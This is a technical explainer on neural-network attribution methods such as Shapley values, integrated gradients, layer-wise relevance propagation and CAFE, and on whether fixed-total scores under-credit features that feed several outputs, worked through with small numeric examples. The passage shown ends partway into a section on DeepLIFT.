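# Attribution Methods with Fixed Totals and Features That Serve Several Roles

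## What attribution scores are and which sums are fixed

A neural network computes outputs from inputs. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each label it can choose. A language model takes in text and returns one number for each word or word fragment that could come next. These numbers are called logits. A final function, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every step of the computation, but there are millions or billions of steps, and they do not show which pixels or words mattered. To estimate this, attribution methods give each input, or each internal part of the network, an attribution score, which is a number for how much that input or part contributed to one output.

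In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use one definition for scores of inputs, internal components and training examples, and argue that the methods for all three rely on the same few techniques. Scores for training examples concern how training shaped the network, while scores for inputs and components concern what the trained network does with one input.

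Many attribution methods require scores to add up to a fixed total, which makes them easy to read as shares of that total. If the method fixes the total of one input's scores across all outputs, a higher score for one output leaves less for the others. An input that contributes to several outputs may then look less important than it is. Fixing the total of all inputs' scores for a single output does not create this trade-off.

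### Baselines and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network F at an input x as a list of numbers (a1, …, an), each giving the contribution of one component of x relative to a baseline input x′. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline is a neutral input that represents this absence, such as an all-black image for object recognition.

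Attribution scores can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product x1·x2 with both inputs at 1. It uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along the straight path from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input has changed. Both results are valid because they compare the same input with different baselines.

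Completeness is the requirement that the scores for one output account for the whole of its change from the baseline:

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′)

The same condition goes by several names. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "completeness". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) lists two synonyms, "summation to delta", used with the DeepLIFT method, and "efficiency", from game theory. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) adds "local accuracy", the term used with SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values (a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint payoff among players). Economists had earlier studied how to split the cost of a project among participants with different demands, which Sundararajan and colleagues point out is mathematically the same task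 with the baseline at zero.

They defend completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, and think it is clearly desirable when someone uses the model's output as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium. Hancox-Li and Kumar allow that additivity suits some purposes but object to treating it as obviously desirable. In a linear model, an input's score is its coefficient times its change from the baseline, and these products naturally add up to the change in the output. Complex models pick up interactions among correlated inputs, so a user who reads each score as the effect of changing that one input will be misled. The objection is fair, but it concerns how inputs combine within a single output, so it does not settle whether an input loses credit by serving several outputs.

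### A network with two outputs

A very small network is enough to pose the question. It has three inputs and two outputs:

A = 2x1 + x2

B = 2x1 + x3

Every input is 1 and the baseline sets every input to 0, so A and B both rise from 0 to 3. a(i,j) denotes the score of input i for output j. Both outputs are linear, so each score in the table is the input's coefficient in that output times the input's change from the baseline.

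| | Score for A | Score for B | Total across outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total across inputs | 3 | 3 | |

Here x1 is a multi-role feature, meaning an input, unit or learned feature that contributes to more than one output or more than one later computation. Completeness fixes the total of each column at 3 but puts no condition on the rows. So in this network, x1's score of 2 for B does not reduce its score of 2 for A.

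The table scores one output at a time, which is the normal practice. Ancona and colleagues define a score only with respect to a chosen output. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) note that SHAP users routinely compute a separate explanation for each output.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Scores of 0, 0 and 3 for A would also satisfy it, and would credit A entirely to x3, which A does not use. Every method therefore adds further rules. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues require an input to score zero if the output does not depend on it.

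A more direct measure of an input's importance is its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in an output when we set that input to its baseline value and leave the others unchanged. Setting x1 to 0 lowers both A and B from 3 to 1, so its effect on each output is 2, the same as its score for that output.

That agreement is specific to linear models. Ancona and colleagues compared four gradient-based methods with Occlusion-1, which removes one input at a time, and proved that all five give the same scores when the model is linear. When the model is nonlinear, none of the five gives scores that match the effect of removal for every possible group of inputs, because one number per input can't capture the interactions. Leave-one-out effects in particular need not add up to any fixed total.

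Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction for relevance propagation, a family of methods that passes the output's value backwards through the layers. Its scores describe how the output is divided among the inputs, but not how the output would change if the inputs changed.

### Where else a constraint can fall

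Suppose a method required each input's scores across outputs to sum to 1. Dividing each row of the table by its total gives x1 scores of 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, x2 a score of 1 for A, and x3 a score of 1 for B. x2 then looks twice as important to A as x1, although x1 supplies two thirds of A's value. Scaling each column back up to 3 restores completeness but does not fix this. For A, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 2, which reverses their actual contributions even though the column total is correct.

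Slot attention uses similar two-step arithmetic, though as part of a network's own computation. It sorts the contents of an image into a small set of vectors, called slots, ideally one per object. In the version described in *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026), a softmax runs across the slots, so each image patch's weights over all slots sum to one. The paper says this makes the slots compete and encourages them to specialize. A second normalization then makes each slot's weights over all patches sum to one; *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) shows the two steps side by side. This is not a problem for grouping patches into objects, but anyone who read the weights as importance scores would under-report a patch that two slots both need.

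A method can also restrict the rows without fixing their sum. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed a separate map of pixel scores for each label of a digit classifier and found that many relevant pixels served several roles, with positive scores in more than one map. Their method sets a pixel to zero in the map for the chosen label if the pixel has a higher score for another label.

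The effect appears if B in the example becomes 3x1 − x3. A is now 3 and B is 2, so A is the network's answer. But x1 scores 2 for A and 3 for B, so the map for A drops it. Only x2 remains, with a score of 1 out of an output of 3.

Gupta and Arora do this because a pixel that favors a rival label even more does little to explain why the chosen label won. The competitive maps also passed a basic test that earlier maps had failed. When researchers randomized the network's weights, the earlier maps barely changed. The method is a sensible way to show what singles out A, but it leaves out two thirds of what went into A.

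Inside a network the sums become local. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output's value, which they call its relevance, and distribute it backwards one layer at a time. For each neuron, the amounts that go back to the neurons feeding it must add up to its own relevance. That is a sum over sources for one destination. (The attention weights in a language model obey a constraint of the same shape: for each position in the text, the weights on the positions it draws from sum to one.)

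No such limit applies to what a neuron receives. Its relevance is the sum of what comes back from all the neurons it feeds. In the seven-neuron network that Bach and colleagues use as an illustration, neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so it receives relevance for both roles, and its total is the amount from 5 plus the amount from 6.

Together, these two rules produce conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer, from the output back to the input, sum to the same total. Sarpong and Commey observe that conservation implies completeness, since the input relevances must also sum to that total. Gibaru and Nyiri found that conservation held to within rounding error on VGG-16, an image classifier, although some rules assigned part of the output to the network's constant terms. Each total belongs to one output, and *What is relevant in a text document?* describes running the redistribution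 separately for each possible label. A unit with many roles can take a larger share of a layer's total, which leaves less for the other units in that layer, but its share for one label does not reduce its share for another.

### Duplicates, partners and shared units

Two other situations make scores misleading and are easy to mistake for the multi-role case. Both can arise with a single output.

In one case, the inputs duplicate each other. Let the output be the larger of x1 and x2, with both at 1 and the baseline at 0. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a classifier of handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit and Occlusion-1 did not. They then deleted pixels in order of score.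 Deleting the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 had more effect at first, but after about 20 deletions, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients had more. Their explanation is that each central pixel matters little while the others are present, but the group matters a good deal.

In the other situation, inputs work only jointly, as in the product x1·x2. Removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2, twice the output. Zhang and colleagues say the main weakness of direct removal is that it fails to capture such joint effects.

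A complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each input 1/2 in both situations, so you cannot tell from a score of 1/2 whether an input is a spare copy or an indispensable partner. A fixed total contributes to this loss of information. The loss occurs within one column of the score table, among inputs to the same output, whereas the roles of a multi-role feature lie along a row. In the small network, x1 has no copy and needs no partner, because its contribution to A is 2 whatever the values of x2 and x3.

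All of this assumes that the units being scored are sensible. Pixels and words are fairly natural units, but the choice is less obvious inside a network. Individual neurons often do not match single concepts, and a neuron or other unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Researchers therefore often prefer to work with learned features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that each stand for one concept. A common way to find them is with a sparse dictionary, which reconstructs each pattern of activity from a few directions in a large set.

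One cause, though not the only one, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and they share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of another cause, starting with two features that each sit on their own neuron. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Such a neuron can have several roles, contributing to two outputs, because it carries two concepts that each contribute to only one. A single score for the neuron combines the contributions of both concepts.

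## Sharing one output among its inputs: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values and integrated gradients are two of the most common attribution methods, and both satisfy completeness. Both explain one output at a time. An input can feed several internal computations that lead to that output, but it gets a single score for all of these roles, whose size depends on how the inputs combine.

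### How each method computes a score

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in a 1953 paper on cooperative games. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S of players can earn. When the method is applied to a network, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. In the simplest version, all other inputs stay at the baseline.

Now let the inputs join the group one at a time. An input's marginal contribution is the change in the output when it joins, which can depend on who joined earlier. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give the example of three players who join in the order 2, 3, 1. Player 2 receives v(2) − v(∅), player 3 receives v(2,3) − v(2), and player 1 receives v(1,2,3) − v(2,3). The Shapley value of input i is the average of its marginal contributions over all n! orders of the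 n inputs:

φi = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [v(i and the inputs before it) − v(the inputs before it)]

Completeness holds because, within any one order, each step starts from the output that the previous step reached. The contributions therefore add up to the full change from the baseline, and so do their averages. In practice, people average over a random sample of orders because there are too many to average over them all. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, put the number at about 3.2 × 10^1930 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

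Integrated gradients moves all the inputs at once, along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGi = (xi − xi′) × ∫ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes when xi alone changes. The integral averages this rate over the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in xi. The sum of these products over all inputs is the total change in F along the path, F(x) − F(x′). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove this in three lines in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, using the fundamental theorem of line integrals.

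Schut and colleagues combine the two methods. Their method puts the inputs in random order, then moves them from baseline to actual value in batches, using integrated gradients within each batch. The result is the Shapley value when each batch contains one input, and integrated gradients when a single batch contains them all.

### What completeness adds to the other axioms

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes four requirements that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. Completeness means that the scores add up to the whole payoff. Symmetry means that interchangeable players receive equal scores. Under linearity, a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's scores in each. The null-player rule gives a score of zero to a player who never changes any group's payoff.

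Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, use a closely related list of axioms to describe the methods that remain without completeness. These methods, the semi-values, all average marginal contributions but differ in how they weight groups of different sizes. Adding completeness leaves only the Shapley value. Completeness fixes how much weight small and large groups get, and changing those weights can reorder the inputs. It can therefore affect rankings, although Li and colleagues report a common view that it is just a normalization, redundant for anyone who only wants to rank the inputs.

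Other sets of axioms also lead to the Shapley value. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) replaces symmetry and linearity with monotonicity: a player whose marginal contributions are always at least as large in one game as in another must score at least as high in the first game. Completeness is still required, but it is far from sufficient by itself. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any probabilities over the joining orders produce complete scores, but only equal probabilities produce the Shapley value.

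Uniqueness was harder to establish for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an argument for it, but later authors found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then established uniqueness with four separate sets of axioms. One set starts with completeness, linearity, the null-player rule and a ban on negative scores when no input lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy all four are averages over paths from the baseline to the input along which no individual input reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such average, over paths that change one input at a time. If the method must also use a single path, treat interchangeable inputs alike and give the same scores whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the only possible path is the straight line, which integrated gradients uses.

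Three of the four sets of axioms include completeness explicitly. The fourth starts from a rule for products of powers, in which each input's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. These shares sum to one, so this set includes completeness too. Sarpong and Commey caution that such results still depend on assumptions, because each result fixes in advance the class of methods it compares.

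Schut and colleagues prove that the two methods share eight axioms, completeness among them. They can still disagree completely about a particular input.

### Three cases against the leave-one-out effect

The table compares both methods with the leave-one-out effect on three small functions. The baseline is zero for every input.

| Function and input | Total to share | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out effects |
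|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) | 24 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24, 24, 24 |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.99) | 1 | 0.505, 0.495 | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0, at (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the product, the output stays at 0 until the last input is added, then jumps to 24. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 8. For integrated gradients, the rate of change for x1 is x2·x3, which is 3t × 4t = 12t² at point t on the path. This rate averages 4 over the path, and x1 changes by 2, so its score is also 8. The same calculation gives 8 for the other two inputs. But removing any one input reduces the output from 24 to 0, a drop three times that input's score.

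The methods agree only when every input has the same exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1^100·x2 with both inputs set to 2, where the output is 2^101. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 to x1 and 1/101 to x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the second split more equitable because x1 enters the multiplication far more often. However, setting either input to zero still makes the whole output zero.

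For the maximum, the two methods give different scores. On the straight path, x1 equals t and x2 equals 0.99t, so x1 is always larger. The output therefore responds only to x1, and integrated gradients gives x1 the whole output. If x2 rises to 1.01, the scores become 0 for x1 and 1.01 for x2. At an exact tie, the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the path, so integrated gradients is undefined. Shapley values are less sensitive to such small changes. With x2 at 0.99, if x1 joins first it contributes 1 and x2 adds nothing, and if x2 joins first it contributes 0.99 and x1 adds 0.01. The averages are 0.505 for x1 and 0.495 for x2. Both methods score x1 far above its leave-one-out effect, which is 0.01 because x2 is an almost perfect substitute.

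The function in the last row equals 1 when two binary inputs agree. It is 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the total to share is zero. The inputs are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and both must be zero. Yet changing either input alone changes the output from 1 to 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input joins first lowers the output by 1 and whichever joins second raises it by 1, so each input's score is the average of −1 and +1, which is zero. Integrated gradients needs a version of the function that also covers values between 0 and 1, such as 1 − x1 − x2 + 2·x1·x2. The sensitivity to each input then rises from −1 at the baseline to +1 at the end of the path, and averages to zero.

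Harsanyi dividends, which Il Idrissi and colleagues present as another way to calculate Shapley values, explain all three rows. A group's dividend is what the group adds to the output beyond the dividends of the smaller groups within it. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members. The leave-one-out effect gives each member the full dividend, because removing any member eliminates the dividend.

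In the product, the only dividend is 24, and it belongs to all three inputs together. In the maximum, x1 alone has a dividend of 1, x2 alone has 0.99, and the pair has −0.99 because the inputs overlap. An input's Shapley value includes half of the pair's dividend, while its leave-one-out effect includes all of it. So x1's Shapley value is 1 − 0.495 = 0.505, and its leave-one-out effect is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. In the agreement function, each input alone has a dividend of −1 and the pair has +2, so each input's Shapley value is −1 + 1 = 0 and its leave-one-out effect is −1 + 2 = 1.

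A method with a fixed total can therefore score an input below or above its leave-one-out effect, so it has no general bias against inputs that serve several roles. An input's Shapley value is lower than its leave-one-out effect when its shared dividends are positive, as with inputs that are multiplied together, and higher when they are negative, as with substitutes.

In the agreement function, a multi-role feature loses credit within a single output. x1 lowers the output by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 when x2 is already present, but its score of zero shows neither role. Completeness and symmetry are enough to force that score, but dropping completeness would not necessarily change it. The Banzhaf value, a semi-value that weights all groups equally, does not guarantee completeness, yet it also averages −1 and +1 to zero here.

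### When the scores do no better than guessing

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model will do if an input changes a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tests whether complete and linear methods support that use. In its setup, a user who sees only the attribution scores must choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the current input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls.

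A good decision rule would have high specificity (it keeps the first hypothesis when that is true) and high sensitivity (it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true). The theorem concerns the rates that a rule can guarantee for every model in the class:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin already achieves equality. So no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee more than random guessing.

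The result holds under three conditions. First, the method must be complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function. Second, the baseline must put some weight on values outside the small interval that the user is asking about. Third, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this third condition.

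The idea behind the proof is simplest with one input. Completeness makes the score equal to F(x) − F(x′), whatever F does in between. Raising or lowering the model near the baseline, while keeping it fixed near x, can therefore give the score any value without changing the slope at x. This means that a model that rises at x and one that falls there can have the same score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how this can mislead. In the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person at x = 1 has an output of 2, against a population average of 0, so the score is 2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but any move from x = 1 lowers it.

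A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such failures happen, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

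In a linear model, the scores do reveal the behavior. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. Running the model repeatedly with altered inputs also works if its output can't change too abruptly. In the paper's example, a user wants to know whether ten watermark pixels affect an X-ray classifier. About 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms.

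Researchers disagree about which axiom is responsible. Bilodeau and colleagues blame the influence of a distant baseline and completeness, because the sum it fixes has little to do with local behavior. Li and colleagues blame linearity. Many games have Shapley values of zero for every player, and by linearity, adding such a game to a model changes the model's behavior but not its scores. They also found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking was the best possible order for adding players one by one and keeping the payoff high throughout, but the worst possible order for the sum of the two games. Both axioms matter, because completeness alone breaks the link between score and slope when there is a single input, and linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

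Schut and colleagues reply that these axioms limit performance on some tasks but not on all. They deleted pixels in order of score, replacing each with its baseline value, and measured how much of the classifier's output remained on average, where lower is better. On ResNet50, an image classifier, their sampled version of the combined method scored 0.014, integrated gradients scored 0.060 and a random order scored 0.160. This is good evidence that complete scores can identify pixels that matter. But deletion moves pixels all the way to the baseline, and the scores measure something much closer to that than to a small local change. When they compared five baselines, the best deletion result always came from scores that used the same baseline as the test.

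The theorem is less alarming for multi-role features than it sounds. It shows that a score is a poor guide to small changes, in either direction, but not that inputs with several roles score too low.

### The dispute over the fixed total

Kumar and colleagues question whether Shapley values suit the problem at all. One of their objections concerns the value function v. A trained model needs all its inputs, so someone must choose how to define its output when only some are known. They can average over the data that fit the known inputs, or fill in the missing inputs independently of the known ones.

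With the first option, adding a redundant input can change the scores even though the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and both are now 1. The expected output is 0 if only one of them is known and 1 if both are, so each scores 1/2. Now add C, an exact copy of B. A's score rises to 2/3, because A completes the pair unless it is added first. B and C score 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3, which is less than B's original 1/2. The second option avoids giving credit to inputs that the model ignores, but it runs the model on impossible data, such as B = 1 with C = −1. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22.

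They also object to how the total is split. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, each input gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the others. And they doubt that additive shares match how people explain things, borrowing an example about beetles whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if they carry either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. People tend to prefer necessary causes in an explanation, and temperature is the only one here. Its leave-one-out effect is 1, while each mutation's is 0. The Shapley values rank temperature first but don't show that the wings can't grow long without it.

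Such misreadings appear to happen in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists using the SHAP software misunderstood the scores and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

*Beyond Shapley Values* accepts part of this criticism. Il Idrissi and colleagues agree that the usual axioms give little reason to prefer Shapley values for explaining models. They make an exception for completeness, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They think much of SHAP's appeal comes from its scores adding up to the prediction, and that the choice of value function matters more than how the method divides the total.

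One of their examples supports this. A model adds two independent inputs, X1 and X2, and does not use a third, X3, which has correlation ρ with X1. When ρ is 0.8, Shapley values assign 0.34 of the output's variance to X1, 0.5 to X2 and 0.16 to X3. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of scores sum to 1, so the fixed total can't be the reason Shapley values give credit to an unused input.

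The defense works if the user wants to explain the difference from the baseline, but the scores still cannot safely be read as effects of removal. In the agreement function, the scores are zero because they are tied to the prediction, which is the same at (1, 1) as at the baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prefer to give up completeness because they consider it overly restrictive when combined with the null-player rule. For any function that depends on only one input, these two rules determine every score. If linearity is also required, the scores for a smooth model must equal its gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also vary smoothly with the model, the maximum size of that remainder depends on how far the model is from linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient-based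 scores, such as a tendency to merely trace the edges in an image, may therefore also affect any method that satisfies these rules.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. It starts with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In two dimensions, an input gets credit if its value lies within the box's range for that input. The credit is larger when the box is wider in the other direction, because the other input then restricts the output less. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these box models, so the same weighted sum of their scores gives approximate scores for the model. As the boxes shrink, the score of x1 approaches the average output with x1 held fixed and the other input varied evenly from 0 to 1.

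For the maximum of 1 and 0.99, this gives scores of 1 and about 0.99. Both near-duplicates get almost full credit, and their scores sum to nearly twice the output. In the continuous version of the agreement function, each input scores 1/2 instead of 0. But for a model that returns x1, the unused input x2 also scores 1/2. The framework allows other starting scores for the boxes, but this version shows how much the ordinary axioms protect against results like this.

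### Separate scores for positive and negative influence

Another remedy keeps the total and reports two scores for each input. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) does this to handle conflicts, where one input cancels the effect of another. In its example, a hospital system estimates a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the estimate, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Giving both facts a score of zero would hide that their effects cancelled out.

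CAFE works forward through the network. An input above its baseline, or reference value, starts with a positive score equal to the difference, and an input below it starts with a negative score. At each linear step, the method multiplies the scores by the connection weights. A negative weight turns positive influence into negative influence and vice versa, but the method never subtracts one from the other. It tracks the influence of the network's constant terms, called biases, separately.

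The difficult step is the activation function, where a neuron may respond to some inputs and ignore others. ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. CAFE compares the neuron's actual output with the output it would give if only the positive influences, or only the negative ones, were present. The conflict sensitivity, a setting between 0 and 1, determines how much of the influence that cancels out between positive and negative is included in the scores.

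In the small network that Dejl and colleagues use to compute the agreement function, the inputs cancel at two hidden neurons, and the output of 1 comes entirely from a bias. All the other methods they tried gave both inputs a score of zero. With conflict sensitivity set to 1, CAFE gives each input scores of +1 and −1, and gives the bias +1. Together, the positive and negative scores still add up to the output's change from the reference, so CAFE satisfies a version of completeness. Because only the net amounts have a fixed total, each input's opposing roles remain visible.

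A revised version of the work, *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), suggests that such conflicts are common. It defines a conflict as a case where one set of inputs can at least partly reverse a change that another set causes. Its example is a neuron that computes ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2), where x1 stands for chest pain and x2 for pain that worsens with breathing. When both are 1, the output is 0, and gradient-based methods give both inputs zero. Without x2, the output would be 0.9. Shapley values would be 0.45 and −0.45, which reveals the conflict at half its size. In the fully connected networks examined, an average of 49 percent of neurons took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods missed.

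The original experiments used artificial data in which some inputs switched off the effects of others, so that the expected scores were known. In the setting with two ordinary inputs, two switches and ReLU neurons, the typical error was 3.18 for integrated gradients, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 0.35 for CAFE at full conflict sensitivity. CAFE's error was 3.27 with the sensitivity at zero, so the improvement came from counting canceled influence. However, the test was designed to favor methods that count canceled influence, which CAFE was built to do.

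Results on real data were closer. The researchers used four public datasets on subjects such as credit and income, plus hospital records, and measured how well the scores predicted the model's response to substantial changes in its inputs. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, for the smaller of two sizes of change, the best CAFE setting had an error of 10.73, compared with 10.75 for sampled Shapley values and 10.84 for integrated gradients. The gap was wider on home-loan data, where the errors were 11.64, 12.23 and 13.60 respectively. On income data, a gradient-based variant of SHAP was slightly better than CAFE. Intermediate sensitivity usually worked best. The researchers merged CAFE's two scores into one for this comparison, so the figures do not measure what a reader gains from seeing the two separately.

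## Explaining several outputs at once

A method could score all outputs jointly, so that an input's credit for one output depended on its credit for another. An input might then lose credit because it has several roles. Biccari and colleagues proved that the Shapley axioms rule this out.

### Why the axioms keep outputs separate

In their setup, a group S of inputs has a list of payoffs v(S), one for each output, and each input gets a list of scores. Completeness requires the scores for each output to add up to the full change in that output, and linearity carries over. The other two axioms become weaker. One requires equal lists only for inputs that are interchangeable for every output, and the other requires zero scores only for inputs that affect no output. This seems to leave room for mixing, because no axiom directly forbids giving an input credit for output A based on its effect on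 output B.

The proof fills the gap with very simple games. Each game has a set T of inputs and one output, A, that equals 1 when every input in T is present and 0 otherwise. All other outputs stay at 0. Inputs outside T don't affect any output, so they score 0 for all of them. The inputs in T are interchangeable, so they all get the same list of scores. By completeness, these lists must add up to 1 for A and 0 for every other output. Each input in T therefore scores 1/|T| for A, where |T| is the number of inputs in T, and 0 for every other output.

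Every game is a weighted sum of games like these, with the Harsanyi dividends as weights, so linearity extends the result to all models. An input's score for A then depends only on A and equals the ordinary Shapley value.

A joint explanation must violate at least one of the four axioms, but the theorem does not determine which. Gupta and Arora remove a pixel from one label's map if it scores higher for another label, which violates completeness. A method that mixed outputs but kept completeness, symmetry and linearity would, in some model, give credit to an input that affects nothing. Biccari and colleagues suggest replacing completeness with a weighted total across outputs, relaxing linearity, or introducing preferences among outputs, but they do not develop any of these suggestions into a method.

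When each output is explained separately, an input that serves ten outputs doesn't have its score divided among them. If it adds 2 to each output, it scores 2 in each of the ten explanations. An input that adds 2 to one output and nothing to the other nine also scores 2 for that output, so someone who reads only that explanation can't tell the two inputs apart.

Biccari and colleagues also ran an experiment on 15,931 sets of blood and clinical measurements. They trained one network to predict age, sex and MetSCORE, an index of metabolic risk, and three separate networks of the same design, one for each output. They then compared how important the inputs were in the shared network and in the separate ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, was 0.987 for age, 0.995 for MetSCORE and 0.974 for sex. The rank correlations, in the same order, were 0.946,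 0.900 and 0.864. The shared network trained in 89 seconds, compared with 249 for the other three together, but it explained slightly less of the variation in age (62 percent, compared with 65).

This is good evidence that joint training left the relative importance of the inputs mostly unchanged. It does not test the theorem, which is about a single fixed model and needs no data. It also provides little evidence about under-reporting, because both measures of agreement do not depend on overall scale. Halving every score in the shared network would have left the similarities the same.

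### Probabilities that must sum to one

Under-reporting does occur when the outputs are class probabilities. By linearity, an input's scores for all the classes add up to its score for the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, whatever the inputs are, so the null-player rule makes the score zero:

φi(p1) + … + φi(pm) = φi(p1 + … + pm) = φi(1) = 0

Each row of the score table now has a fixed total of zero. The argument doesn't use completeness. Integrated gradients obeys the same identity, and so do leave-one-out effects, because the probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the removal. The constraint comes from the softmax, so changing the attribution method does not remove it.

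Suppose the outputs of the small network from the first section, A = 2x1 + x2 and B = 2x1 + x3, are the logits of a two-class model. With every input at 1, both probabilities are 1/2. Removing x1 lowers both logits from 3 to 1, more than removing any other input would, but the probabilities stay at 1/2 because they depend only on A − B, which is x2 − x3. So x1 scores zero for both probabilities.

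If we add a third class whose logit is always 0, the probabilities of A, B and the third class become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. Without x1 they would be 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. So x1 raises the probabilities of A and B by about 0.066 each and lowers that of the third class by about 0.131. x2 contributes only half as much as x1 to A's logit, but it raises A's probability by 0.228, and most of that increase comes from B.

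*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the general rule for small changes. An input raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds its average effect on all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. For x1, the effect on A's logit is 2 and the weighted average is 1.95, because A and B together have nearly all the probability.

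### DeepLIFT's two adjustments

DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) recommend applying it to logits when the network ends in a softmax or a sigmoid (the two-class version of the softmax).

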